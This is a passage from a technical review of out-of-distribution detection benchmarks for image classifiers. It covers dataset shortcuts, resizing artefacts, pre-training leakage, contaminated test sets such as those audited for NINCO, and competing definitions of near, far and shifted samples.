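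The convolutional networks do worse. One of them, trained on CIFAR-100, rates a house number as more familiar than an in-distribution image in almost a quarter of cases. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is therefore saturated for large pre-trained transformers with a suitable detector, but not for all models.

The choice of detector has a large effect on the results. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, replacing entropy with the Mahalanobis distance raises the score of one convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, from 90.98% to 98.72%, but lowers the scores of the four transformers to between 95.35% and 97.66%.

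Scores jumped to these levels in 2021. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has many thousands of categories, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OoD set, the best published AUROC had been about 85%. Their best model reached 96.23% with the Mahalanobis detector, and 98.52% with the two datasets swapped.

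To see how much detectors could still improve, they also tried the task by hand. A program showed a random mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, twenty at a time, and the person clicked on every image that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Over 3,780 images the average AUROC was 95.90%. This is a rough estimate, and a person who can only click yes or no is at a disadvantage against a detector that gives each image a graded score. Still, it suggests that the remaining errors are on hard images. Some aren't errors at all, because the two datasets overlap in places.

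A detector with an AUROC of 96% can still make many mistakes at any practical threshold. At the threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the best model of Fort and colleagues also flagged 18.73% of the in-distribution CIFAR-100 images. The equivalent figure for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 1.90%, so "saturated" describes the pair with SVHN much better than the pair with CIFAR-100.

### Colour, sharpness and file size

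The images of house numbers in SVHN are smoother than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, with less contrast and fewer details. These differences have nothing to do with what the images show.

Serrà and colleagues tested compressed file size alone as a detector. Treating larger PNG files as a sign of OoD images gave an AUROC of 7.7% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The reverse rule, which treats smaller files as a sign of OoD images, therefore correctly ranks 92.3% of pairs containing one image from each dataset. That beats the softmax entropy of four of the six convolutional networks in the table above, although the rule involves no training and uses no information about the image classes. Its AUROC is about 100% on other simple images, such as handwritten digits and flat colours, but only about 52% on CIFAR-100 and zero on random noise, which hardly compresses.

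Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, ran a similar check on purpose. They measured how much neighbouring pixels differ,

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels. A row of four grey values 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 gives 0.03, whereas 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 3. An image then counts as suspicious if its total lies far from the training average, in either direction. This alone achieved an AUROC of 85.88% on SVHN.

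These checks prove that a shortcut exists, but not that a given classifier uses it. The mistakes that Fort and colleagues examined are partly evidence against that. The house numbers that their transformer scored as most similar to CIFAR-100 were 2s, 5s and 6s in an especially wiggly typeface, which do look like worms, a CIFAR-100 class. The model also mistook a blurry digit on a deep blue background for a cloud. It therefore seems to respond to shape and content as well as to smoothness. But a high AUROC on this pair could be due to either smoothness or content, and a test of whether a detector detects unfamiliar objects should distinguish between the two.

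### Resizing artefacts

The resized LSUN and ImageNet sets contain an accidental cue. They come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced ODIN, and became two of the most popular OoD sets for CIFAR-10.

Shrinking a photograph to 32 × 32 pixels replaces each block of pixels with a single one. Good software averages the block, but software that just picks one pixel from it leaves jagged edges and speckle. Tack and colleagues noticed artificial noise of this general kind in both sets and traced it to a faulty resizing procedure. CIFAR-10 images don't have this noise, so a detector can succeed by detecting the noise alone, whatever the pictures show.

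They built corrected versions with a standard resizing function. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 images from each of ten scene classes. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. Their smoothness check no longer detected either set.

They then tested several detectors on the old and new versions, all with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One detector uses a network trained to recognize how far an image has been rotated. Their own method, CSI, trains the network to match altered copies of the same image while telling them apart from rotated copies and from other images. Neither method needs class labels, though CSI also has a version that uses them.

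| Detector | LSUN, old → corrected | ImageNet, old → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 89.2 → 77.7% | 90.5 → 83.2% |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5 → 90.3% | 97.6 → 93.3% |
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 90.7 → 87.5% | 88.3 → 87.4% |
| CSI with labels, MSP | 96.3 → 92.1% | 96.2 → 92.4% |

Every AUROC fell, but by very different amounts. On LSUN, rotation prediction lost 11.5 points and the ordinary classifier lost about three. As a result, rotation prediction, which had been almost level with the ordinary classifier on the old LSUN set, was ten points behind it on the corrected one. CSI's lead over rotation prediction also grew, from 8.3 points to 12.6, as one would expect if the noise had been raising both scores towards the maximum.

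The corrected sets contain newly selected images, so resizing may not account for the whole drop. With ImageNet, removing overlapping classes should have made the test easier, but the scores still fell.

### Pre-training on the "unknown" classes

A CIFAR-100 classifier has no class for automobiles, so an automobile counts as unknown in a benchmark. But if the network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, it was very probably trained on thousands of labelled images of cars. Fine-tuning replaces the classes the network can output, but does not necessarily erase what it learned about distinguishing cars from other things.

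*OODformer* is an even clearer example, because all its models were pre-trained on ImageNet and one of its OoD sets consists of shrunken ImageNet images. The detector may well have been trained on the classes, or even the photographs, that are supposed to be new in the test.

Fort and colleagues compared two transformers pre-trained on the same images, one with labels and one without. They stopped fine-tuning the first early so that both were about equally accurate on CIFAR-100 (88.71% and 88.95%). With the Mahalanobis detector and CIFAR-10 as the OoD set, the AUROC was 93.05% with labels and 88.78% without, so the labels added about four points here. Even the model pre-trained without labels beat the earlier record of 85%, but it had also seen those images during pre-training.

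Pre-training alone is not enough. A ResNet that was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k got only 81.71% on the same test, and a larger one got 90.10%. Pre-training is also not always necessary, since CSI, which starts from random weights and uses no labels, reaches 99.8% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Against CIFAR-100 it gets 89.2%, more than nine points below the pre-trained transformers. It seems that low-level differences can be nearly enough to detect SVHN images, while broad prior knowledge matters more when the OoD images are also photographs of objects.

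Prior knowledge is a fair advantage. People who sort CIFAR images already know what a truck is, as Fort and colleagues point out, and anyone deploying a classifier is free to use a pre-trained one. The scores are therefore relevant to inputs of the kind that pre-training covers, but they don't show what happens with an input that really is new to the network.

Fort and colleagues tested pre-training on a benchmark for identifying bacteria from their DNA. The known classes are bacteria that scientists discovered before 2011, and the OoD test classes are ones discovered after 2016. Pre-training used known bacteria and some discovered in between, so it couldn't include the test classes. It raised the AUROC from 64.75% to 77.49%, which is still far from saturation. Short stretches of DNA are hard to classify for other reasons too, so this result is only suggestive for images.

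### Tuning on OoD data

Many detectors have settings that somebody must choose, such as the size of the small change that ODIN makes to each image. Serrà and colleagues remark that researchers sometimes tune these settings using outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the outliers are often of the same type as those in the test. Tuning on such outliers gives a detector an unfair advantage in the test.

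Very little information is needed for this to matter. Fort and colleagues measured the effect openly, with teams in mind who know roughly which outliers to expect and can collect a few. They took the transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, added ten extra classes to its final layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and trained that layer with a handful of CIFAR-10 images. The score is the total probability of the original classes:

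$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(y = c \mid x),$$

where $K$ is 100. One image per OoD class, ten images altogether, raised the AUROC from 96.23% to 98.70%. In other words, ten images removed about two thirds of the wrongly ordered pairs. With ten images per class the AUROC was 99.46%.

Naming the OoD classes in advance can also improve detection. Fort and colleagues took CLIP and added names for the OoD images to its list of class names. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it from 69.49% to 94.68%. When they instead added the phrase "the opposite of" followed by each familiar name, the AUROC was only 61.37%, lower than with no additions, so the gain came from knowing which OoD classes the test would contain.

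Tuning a detector for expected outliers is acceptable when the paper reports it, and a hospital or factory that knows its likely outliers should use that knowledge. But tuning can make comparisons between detectors misleading. If one detector's settings were chosen with SVHN in mind and another's were not, a gap of two or three points between them on SVHN could come entirely from the tuning.

### What an easy test can still catch

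An easy test is informative when a detector fails it. The weakness of generative models became apparent because house numbers are so obviously different from frogs and trucks. On CIFAR-100, the plain likelihood of Glow had an AUROC of 58.2%, which looks like a mediocre result on a difficult test. Only the easy sets showed that the ranking was reversed, with an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN and 2.4% on images of a single flat colour.

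Tests on blank images, random noise and house numbers also take minutes to run, and they can expose faults that an average over harder sets might hide. For example, the original Mahalanobis detector could accept a plain black image as ID.

A method that does well on an easy pair can still fail on a harder one. In experiments by Tack and colleagues, rotation prediction scored 97.6% with CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When they trained the same method on 30 ImageNet classes and tested it on photographs of places, it scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

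## How many test images are wrongly counted as out-of-distribution?

Many benchmark builders take a second dataset, drop the classes whose names match an ID class, and count every remaining image as OoD. Some of the remaining images still show an ID object, and these contaminate the test set. When a detector correctly accepts one of them as ID, the benchmark counts it as an error.

### What contamination does to the scores

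Let $p$ be the share of the OoD set that shows ID objects, $a$ the share of these images that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of true OoD images that it accepts. The benchmark then records

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{recorded}} = p\,a + (1 - p)\,f.$$

Suppose 20% of the images in an OoD test set show ID objects, and a detector accepts 95% of these, as it does with ordinary ID images. Even if it rejects every true OoD image ($f = 0$), its recorded FPR@95 is 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%. If the mislabelled images score like other ID images, the detector correctly orders only half of the pairs that contain one, so its AUROC is at most 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

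Suppose a fraction $p$ of the images labelled OoD are actually in-distribution, and a detector accepts a fraction $a$ of in-distribution images and $f$ of truly OoD images. Its recorded error rate then exceeds the true rate, $f$, by $p(a - f)$. This excess is larger for better detectors, which have a smaller $f$, so contamination narrows the measured gap between good and mediocre detectors. With 20% contamination and $a$ = 95%, detectors that truly accept 10% and 30% of OoD images would record 27% and 43%.

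The ranking of two detectors can even reverse, because $a$ need not be 95%. An ID object in the background may be small or half hidden, and a weak classifier may miss it. Suppose detector A accepts 95% of the contaminated images and 10% of the true OoD images, while detector B accepts 40% and 20%. Their measured acceptance rates are 27% for A and 24% for B, so B appears better although it accepts twice as many true OoD images.

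*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, in front of some oranges. ImageNet-1k has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. A vision transformer recognized the oranges with enough confidence that the detector accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the image as "squirrel monkey", with such low confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

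### An audit of twelve ImageNet test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of twelve OoD sets used with ImageNet-1k. They counted an image as ID if any object from the 1,000 classes appeared in it, even in the background, and left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

| OoD set | Source of the images | Share showing an ImageNet-1k class |
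|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene from Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist, a wildlife website | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21k | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21k | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21k | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | Classes in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
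| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, sorted by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With a sample of 400 images, the 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points either side of the estimate. More than half of the images in Places and Species are therefore in-distribution (ID), while the share in SSB-easy might be slightly under half.

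Some test classes overlap with ImageNet-1k classes, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination. The curators of Places had chosen 50 scene classes as absent from ImageNet-1k, but one of them was "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet-1k class. In Species, the largest group was fungi, most of which fall under the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom". Other contamination is incidental, where the test class is new but a photograph also shows an object from an ImageNet-1k class. For example, some pictures of the sky contain planes, some pictures of table knives include plates, and many of the pictures of stripes in Textures show zebras.

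Better matching of class names would remove only part of this contamination. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. Excluding every class above or below an ImageNet-1k class in that hierarchy would still miss "alley cat", which is neither above nor below any of the other cat classes, although its photographs show cats that could belong to several of them. All five sets drawn from ImageNet-21k had contamination of at least 20%. Human labellers had sorted one of the two cleanest sets, and the other was restricted to a few plant species.

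It is debatable whether the flying fox picture should count as ID. If a classifier is supposed to name the main subject, "orange" is a wrong answer, and the user might well want the image flagged. Bitterwolf and colleagues follow the assumption behind existing benchmarks, that an OoD image contains no ID object anywhere. Removing pictures like this one from the test at least avoids having to decide whether they are ID or OoD.

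### Do the rankings change?

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer on four of the samples before and after removing the contaminated images. On Species, the FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points for the MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points respectively. Cleaning therefore increased the Mahalanobis detector's advantage by about seven points on both samples, as the formula predicts for the better detector. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the images counted as false positives on Species contained ID objects.

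These results show that contamination inflates error rates and hides differences between detectors. The evidence that it puts detectors in the wrong order is weaker, though Bitterwolf and colleagues did find several changes of rank between the older sets and their own clean one. For a pre-trained vision transformer, ViM was the best detector on the older sets. It adds to the logits a measure of how far an image's features deviate from the directions common in training. On the clean set, the Mahalanobis detector came first. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant that subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole, rose from sixth place to second.

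But the clean set contains different images from different classes, so these changes could come from the choice of classes as well as from the cleaning. A stricter comparison would rank the detectors on the same images before and after cleaning, and in that comparison the reported effect is mainly a wider gap.

### How Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO

The clean set is NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 photographs in 64 OoD classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes for variety and difficulty. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, seven from a set of food photographs, and the rest from other datasets and websites.

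Each candidate class was first checked against WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. To count as out-of-distribution, it had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet-1k class. Sumatran orangutans failed this test because the ImageNet-1k class carries the plain keyword "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. A detector that accepts a Sumatran orangutan as in-distribution therefore isn't clearly wrong. The northern elephant seal, by contrast, falls outside the sea lion class because it lacks external ears.

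They then inspected every image themselves, whereas most earlier projects had paid crowdworkers or student labellers. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, the screen showed a vision transformer's five most probable ID classes for each image. They removed any photograph with a partly visible ID object, any they were unsure about, and any that didn't show the OoD class itself, such as pictures of animal tracks. The suggestions probably made the search more thorough, though they help least with objects that the transformer also misses.

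The classes contain between 31 and 176 images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues compute the FPR@95 for each class and average the 64 values, which gives every class equal weight. They also recommend publishing the individual values, because the average doesn't show how much the classes differ. Their best detector, the Mahalanobis distance with a pre-trained vision transformer, had a mean FPR@95 of 27.5%, but it accepted none of the California pitcher plants and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions.

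Cleaning a test set by content does not remove differences between image sources. As Rozumnyi and colleagues point out, NINCO still takes its OoD images from outside the ImageNet-1k collection, and a detector may be able to use differences in appearance between the two sets of images.

### Tests that any detector should pass

NINCO comes with 17 sets of artificial images, called "OOD unit-tests", which cannot be contaminated because none of the images can contain an ID object. They include black, white and grey images, random single colours, stripes, blobs, several kinds of noise, and photographs with their pixels shuffled. Each set has 400 images in the sizes and file formats of typical ImageNet photographs. A black image is a realistic input if a camera fails or something covers the lens.

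Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images, and they report the number of failures separately from the results on photographs. A detector that accepted every black image and rejected everything else would have an average error rate of less than 6% over the 17 sets.

Many detectors failed some of the 17 tests. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis, which did well on photographs with some networks, each failed several tests with at least 21 of the 26 networks. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all the black, white and grey images as in-distribution but only 2.8% of those in a random colour, while the MSP rejected all the black, white and grey ones. With a vision transformer pre-trained on the same data, the Mahalanobis detector passed every test, so a detector's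 results with one network don't show how it will do with another.

### Relabelling CIFAR-sized test sets by content

Contamination also affects the smaller benchmarks. Tiny-ImageNet, which often supplies the OoD images for CIFAR-10, includes golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and four other breeds of dog, so the conventional test requires a detector to reject these dogs while accepting the ones in CIFAR-10.

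In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) relabelled out-of-distribution test sets in two steps. They first marked whole classes that match an in-distribution (ID) class, then searched the remaining classes for individual images containing ID objects. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this reclassified as ID 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images and 1,305 of 36,500 Places365 images, but only two of 10,000 LSUN images. With CIFAR-100, which has more classes to overlap with, it reclassified 2,502 images from Tiny-ImageNet, 2,727 from Places365 and 2,429 from LSUN.

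NINCO leaves out images wrongly counted as out-of-distribution, while Yang and colleagues move them into the in-distribution test set, so the detector has to accept them. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet to test ODIN, the energy score, and MCD, which trains two classifiers to give different outputs on outliers.

| Detector | FPR@95, original → relabelled | AUROC, original → relabelled |
|---|---|---|
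| ODIN | 0.46 → 55.0% | 99.8 → 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56 → 50.6% | 99.5 → 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01 → 68.6% | 99.9 → 88.9% |

About 12% of the supposed OoD images showed CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that judged images by their content would have had an FPR@95 of at least 11%. The original scores were too good to fit this. ODIN accepted only 46 of the 10,000 images (0.46%). Even if all 46 showed CIFAR-10 classes, ODIN still rejected more than 96% of the images showing those classes, so it was mostly separating the two datasets rather than familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

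A detector that only tells the two datasets apart would do about as badly on the relabelled test as these three did. That test has 11,207 ID images, and the threshold must accept 10,647 of them. Only 10,000 of the ID images are from CIFAR-10, so the other 647 must come from the 1,207 relabelled images, or 54% of them. If the detector can't distinguish the relabelled images from the rest of Tiny-ImageNet, it also accepts 54% of the OoD images.

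The AUROC values fit this explanation less well. The same imaginary detector would score 94.6%. Relabelling alone could lower ODIN's score to 88.8% only if ODIN ranked almost every relabelled image below almost every OoD image. That is unlikely, so the two tests probably differ in some other way too, perhaps in how the images were resized.

Contamination can also do damage during training. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for images from a collection of supposed outliers. If the collection includes dogs, the network learns to be unsure about dogs. When Yang and colleagues used the Tiny-ImageNet training images as outliers for CIFAR-10, classification accuracy fell from 94.94% to 91.87%. They then grouped similar images, and when one class made up more than 80% of a group, they moved the group's unlabelled images into that class. This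 lowered the average FPR@95 from 50.53% to 40.93%, but accuracy recovered only to 92.34%, so contamination may explain just a small part of the lost accuracy. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) still work on this filtering problem in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and discard images that they can't confidently label as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

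### When a training class is designated as OoD

The opposite mistake occurs when someone making a difficult test picks a class that resembles the others and labels it OoD, forgetting that the classifier was trained on it. Images of that class also remain in the fit set, the data that a detector such as Mahalanobis uses to compute its averages and covariance.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a single-author preprint that appears not to have been peer-reviewed, attributes a detector's low score to training data that included the OoD class. The benchmark consisted of scanned documents, and the OoD class was "memo". The detector switched off parts of a transformer, recorded how its representation of each document changed, and compared these changes with those for the training documents. Its AUROC was 32.6%, much worse than guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos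 from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector on ordinary features rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

In the formula at the start of this section, the leak has $p = 1$, since every "OoD" image belongs to a training class. The expected AUROC is then around 50%, higher for unusual classes and lower for typical ones. Balachandran's deliberate leaks with CIFAR images fit this. In 20 of them, the better of two detectors scored between 25% and 78%, with an average of 51%. A leak can therefore produce a score that looks merely mediocre, so nobody would think to look for a mistake.

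Balachandran proposes a diagnostic that doesn't require retraining the network. It raises an alarm if a simple classifier trained with ID and OoD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 95%) while the better of two detectors fitted only on ID data has an AUROC below 65%. The idea is that a class the network was trained on is easy to separate once it is labelled, but a detector fitted on data that includes that class will score it as normal. The diagnostic caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. All 52 tests used the same four networks, so they are far from independent.

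Of 24 standard pairings of a network with an OoD set, only a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OoD data, raised an alarm. Balachandran argues that this pair is intrinsically hard because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 fall among the finer ones of CIFAR-100. This is plausible, since the fit set contained only CIFAR-100 images, both measurements were within two points of their thresholds, and a vision transformer on the same pair raised no alarm. But it also means that an alarm could come from either a leak or a difficult test. Balachandran considers it more reliable to remove the suspect class from the fit set and see whether the detector's score jumps.

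The diagnostic also does not detect contamination by content, where the OoD set contains images of in-distribution classes. STL-10, another collection of small photographs, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so a detector that used only content would have an AUROC of about 55% with STL-10 as the OoD set. The two CIFAR-10 networks had AUROCs of 80.3% and 76.7%, presumably because the datasets look different, and the diagnostic did not flag STL-10.

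The evidence for the leak is fairly strong, since the same class gives a normal score once it is actually excluded from training, and Balachandran repeated the correction with text. The evidence for the diagnostic is weaker, because it detected the original document leak in only two of five runs when applied to the network's ordinary features, as Balachandran recommends. The preprint also does not show that the mistake is common. The split came from Balachandran's own earlier audit, and the paper that introduced the detector's underlying method had correctly held its OoD class out of training.

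### The images that cleaning removes

Even after careful checking, some images can't be confidently called ID or OoD. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet-1k validation images that earlier annotators had assigned to no class. They confirmed 655 as OoD, found an ID object in 962, and dropped 980 as ambiguous. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing no ImageNet-1k class, but 197 of those did contain one.

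Leaving the ambiguous images out is reasonable for a test that scores every decision as right or wrong. A detector can't be fairly penalized for its answer when trained annotators couldn't settle on one, even with reverse image search and several AI models to help them. But a deployed system will receive photographs that are blurred, show half an object, or show a familiar thing behind an unfamiliar one, and FPR@95 on NINCO doesn't measure how a detector handles these ambiguous cases. The 980 dropped images alone are about 2% of the ImageNet-1k validation set, whose images had all passed a human check before being included. Photographs from a camera in ordinary use get no such check, so the share of ambiguous images among them is probably higher.

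## What makes a sample near, far or shifted?

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a photograph of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, a house number from SVHN and a pencil sketch of a cat. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks, but neither includes pickups. None of its classes covers the house number. The sketch shows a cat, which is a CIFAR-10 class, but the training images of cats are photographs.

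Most researchers would call the pickup near OoD, the house number far OoD and the sketch a shifted sample, but for different reasons. Some go by how hard an image is to detect, and others by how closely its label is related to the training labels. A third group compares appearance and meaning separately, and a fourth considers what the classifier has learned to distinguish. The same image can fall into different categories depending on which definition is used.

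### Near as "hard to detect"

Researchers often call a pair of datasets near if detectors do badly on it and far if they do well. Mukhoti and colleagues object that the terms are not well defined without a measure of nearness that doesn't depend on the model.

If nearness is measured by how hard samples are to detect, it can change with the network's training. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and scored images by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis detector does. The AUROC was 63.9% against CIFAR-10 and 53.9% against random noise, so by this measure noise was nearer to CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10's photographs were. They then changed the training, mainly by teaching the network to match altered copies of the same image and separate them from other images.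 The AUROC rose to 78.3% against CIFAR-10 and 99.9% against noise, which reversed the order.

A definition based on detectors' errors is also circular. If "near" means that detectors do badly, near-OoD samples are harder to detect by definition, and their nearness doesn't explain why.

Winkens and colleagues call a pair of distributions near when they are meaningfully similar. They argue that near cases are more common in practice. A system for diagnosing disease, for example, will often receive images of patients with an unusual combination of conditions, but rarely an image from a broken sensor. To measure similarity, they propose the confusion log probability (CLP), which is based on how often a classifier trained on both sets of classes confuses them.

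To compute it, one trains $N$ classifiers on the ID and OoD datasets together, with the labels of both. Let $p_j(k \mid x)$ be the probability that classifier $j$ gives to class $k$ for a test image $x$. The average over the classifiers is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{p_1(k \mid x) + \dots + p_N(k \mid x)}{N}.$$

One then adds up the probabilities of all the ID classes $\mathcal{C}_{in}$, averages the total over the OoD test images $\mathcal{D}_{test}$ and takes the logarithm:

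$$\text{CLP} = \log\left( \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{test}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{test}} \; \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}_{in}} c_k(x) \right).$$

If the classifiers gave pickups an average probability of 0.25 for "truck", 0.15 for "automobile" and almost zero for the other CIFAR-10 classes, the CLP would be $\log 0.40 \approx -0.92$. A CLP closer to zero means that the class is nearer to CIFAR-10.

Winkens and colleagues used five ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise, which have 486 classes in total. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, they obtained the following values for each OoD class. The last column converts these values back to probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

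| OoD images | CLP, farthest to nearest class | Average probability of an ID class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 0.0002% to 1.8% |
| SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |
| Random noise | −15.7 | 0.00002% |

The farthest CIFAR-100 class is about as far from CIFAR-10 as the nearest house-number digit. CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, but also oak trees and oranges, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. When Winkens and colleagues grouped all the classes by how often the networks confused them, apples and oranges were closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes. They label this pair of datasets "near and far", since calling all of CIFAR-100 "near OoD" for a CIFAR-10 classifier is inaccurate.

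The CLP seems to rise with the difficulty of detection. Pickup trucks and buses were among the classes that even the improved network could not distinguish from CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, and they also had some of the highest CLPs. The new training helped most with the nearest images, raising AUROC by 18 points for those with a CLP above −5.

This measure avoids some of the circularity, because the networks used to measure nearness are not the detector being tested. But it still depends on the errors of particular networks, so different networks or a different set of classes would give different values. For far datasets the networks make almost no mistakes, so the ranking depends on tiny probabilities. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is only as reliable as the networks' calibration.

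The CLP can also underestimate difficulty, because its networks learn the OoD classes from labelled examples, whereas a detector usually has none. Two classes may have a low CLP because they are easy to separate once both have labels, but a detector that has learned only one of them may still accept the other as in-distribution.

This measure has no equivalent of "shifted", so it doesn't fit the sketch of a cat. If we label the image "sketch" and add sketches as a new class, the networks can probably recognize them by the pencil lines and white paper, so the CLP will be low and the sketch will count as far OoD. If we label it "cat", it belongs to an ID class and has no CLP as an OoD image.

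### Near as "closely related by label"

Nearness can also be defined using a class hierarchy such as WordNet. The simplest distance $d$ between two classes is the number of steps on the shortest path between them, which can be converted to a similarity of $1/(1+d)$. The path from "cat" to "dog" takes four steps, up through "feline" to "carnivore" and down through "canine", so their similarity is 0.2.

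WordNet places "pickup" one step below "truck", so their similarity is 0.5. By this measure a pickup is closer to a truck than a cat is to a dog, although cats and dogs are separate CIFAR-10 classes. Under a strict reading of the hierarchy, the pickup is ID, since anything below an ID class is a member of it. The house number is far from every class because numbers and physical objects share an ancestor only at the top of the hierarchy. The sketch has a distance of zero if its label is "cat".

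None of this requires a network, but closely related things don't always look alike. *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (Deselaers and Ferrari, 2011) tested the common assumption that visual and semantic similarity go together, and found a positive correlation for the measures it used.

In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) used more measures and found only a weak link between semantic and visual similarity. They compared every pair of CIFAR-100 classes by five semantic measures, all based on WordNet, and five visual ones. The visual measures included differences between pixels, a summary of the scene's layout, and how often five ResNet-32 networks confused the classes. When each group of measures was averaged, the rank correlation between the two groups was 0.23. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders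 are unrelated.) A measure based only on whether two classes were the same or different gave 0.17.

An orchid and a sunflower are close in WordNet because both are flowers, but they look quite different. A photograph of a deer usually has trees in the background and so resembles a photograph of a forest, but WordNet places animals far from forests. Brust and Denzler suggest that part of this mismatch between appearance and WordNet distance comes from reducing an image to a single noun. Full descriptions of the two photographs, such as "a deer standing in a forest" for the first, would be closer in meaning than the nouns.

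The low correlation may also reflect poor measures of visual similarity. The five semantic measures had an average correlation of 0.89 with each other, but the average for the visual measures was only 0.17. A measure that compares images pixel by pixel changes considerably when an image is shifted by a single pixel, which a person would hardly notice.

The hierarchy was better at predicting a classifier's mistakes. Semantic similarity had a correlation of 0.39 with the networks' confusions, compared with 0.21 for the other four visual measures together. Related labels are therefore a moderate guide to which classes a network will confuse, but a hierarchy does not represent style, so it cannot distinguish the sketch from a photograph of a cat.

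### Appearance and meaning as separate axes

Mukhoti and colleagues, in a 2022 preprint that became a workshop paper in 2023, treat visual and semantic similarity as two separate questions. Perceptual similarity is how much an image looks like the training images, and semantic similarity is whether it shows the same concepts. Together they give four categories:

| | Same meaning as the training data | Different meaning |
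|---|---|---|
| **Similar appearance** | ID: a photograph of a cat | Near OoD: a pickup truck |
| **Different appearance** | Shifted: a sketch of a cat | Far OoD: a house number |

Many papers use "semantic shift" for a change in what an image shows and "covariate shift" for a change in how the image looks while its class stays the same. In these terms, a shifted sample has only covariate shift, a near-OoD sample has mainly semantic shift, and a far-OoD sample has both.

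The scheme distinguishes being different from being hard to detect. A near-OoD image is still near OoD even if every detector rejects it, so experiments can test whether such images are harder to detect. Unlike the first two definitions, the scheme also gives the sketch its own category.

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of training classes. Mukhoti and colleagues describe a shifted sample as an altered version $\hat x$ of a training image $x$ that keeps the same most probable label:

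$$\arg\max_c \, p(y_c \mid \hat x) = \arg\max_c \, p(y_c \mid x).$$

A near-OoD sample resembles the training images, but its most probable label lies outside the training classes:

$$\arg\max_c \, p(y_c \mid \hat x) \notin \mathcal{S}.$$

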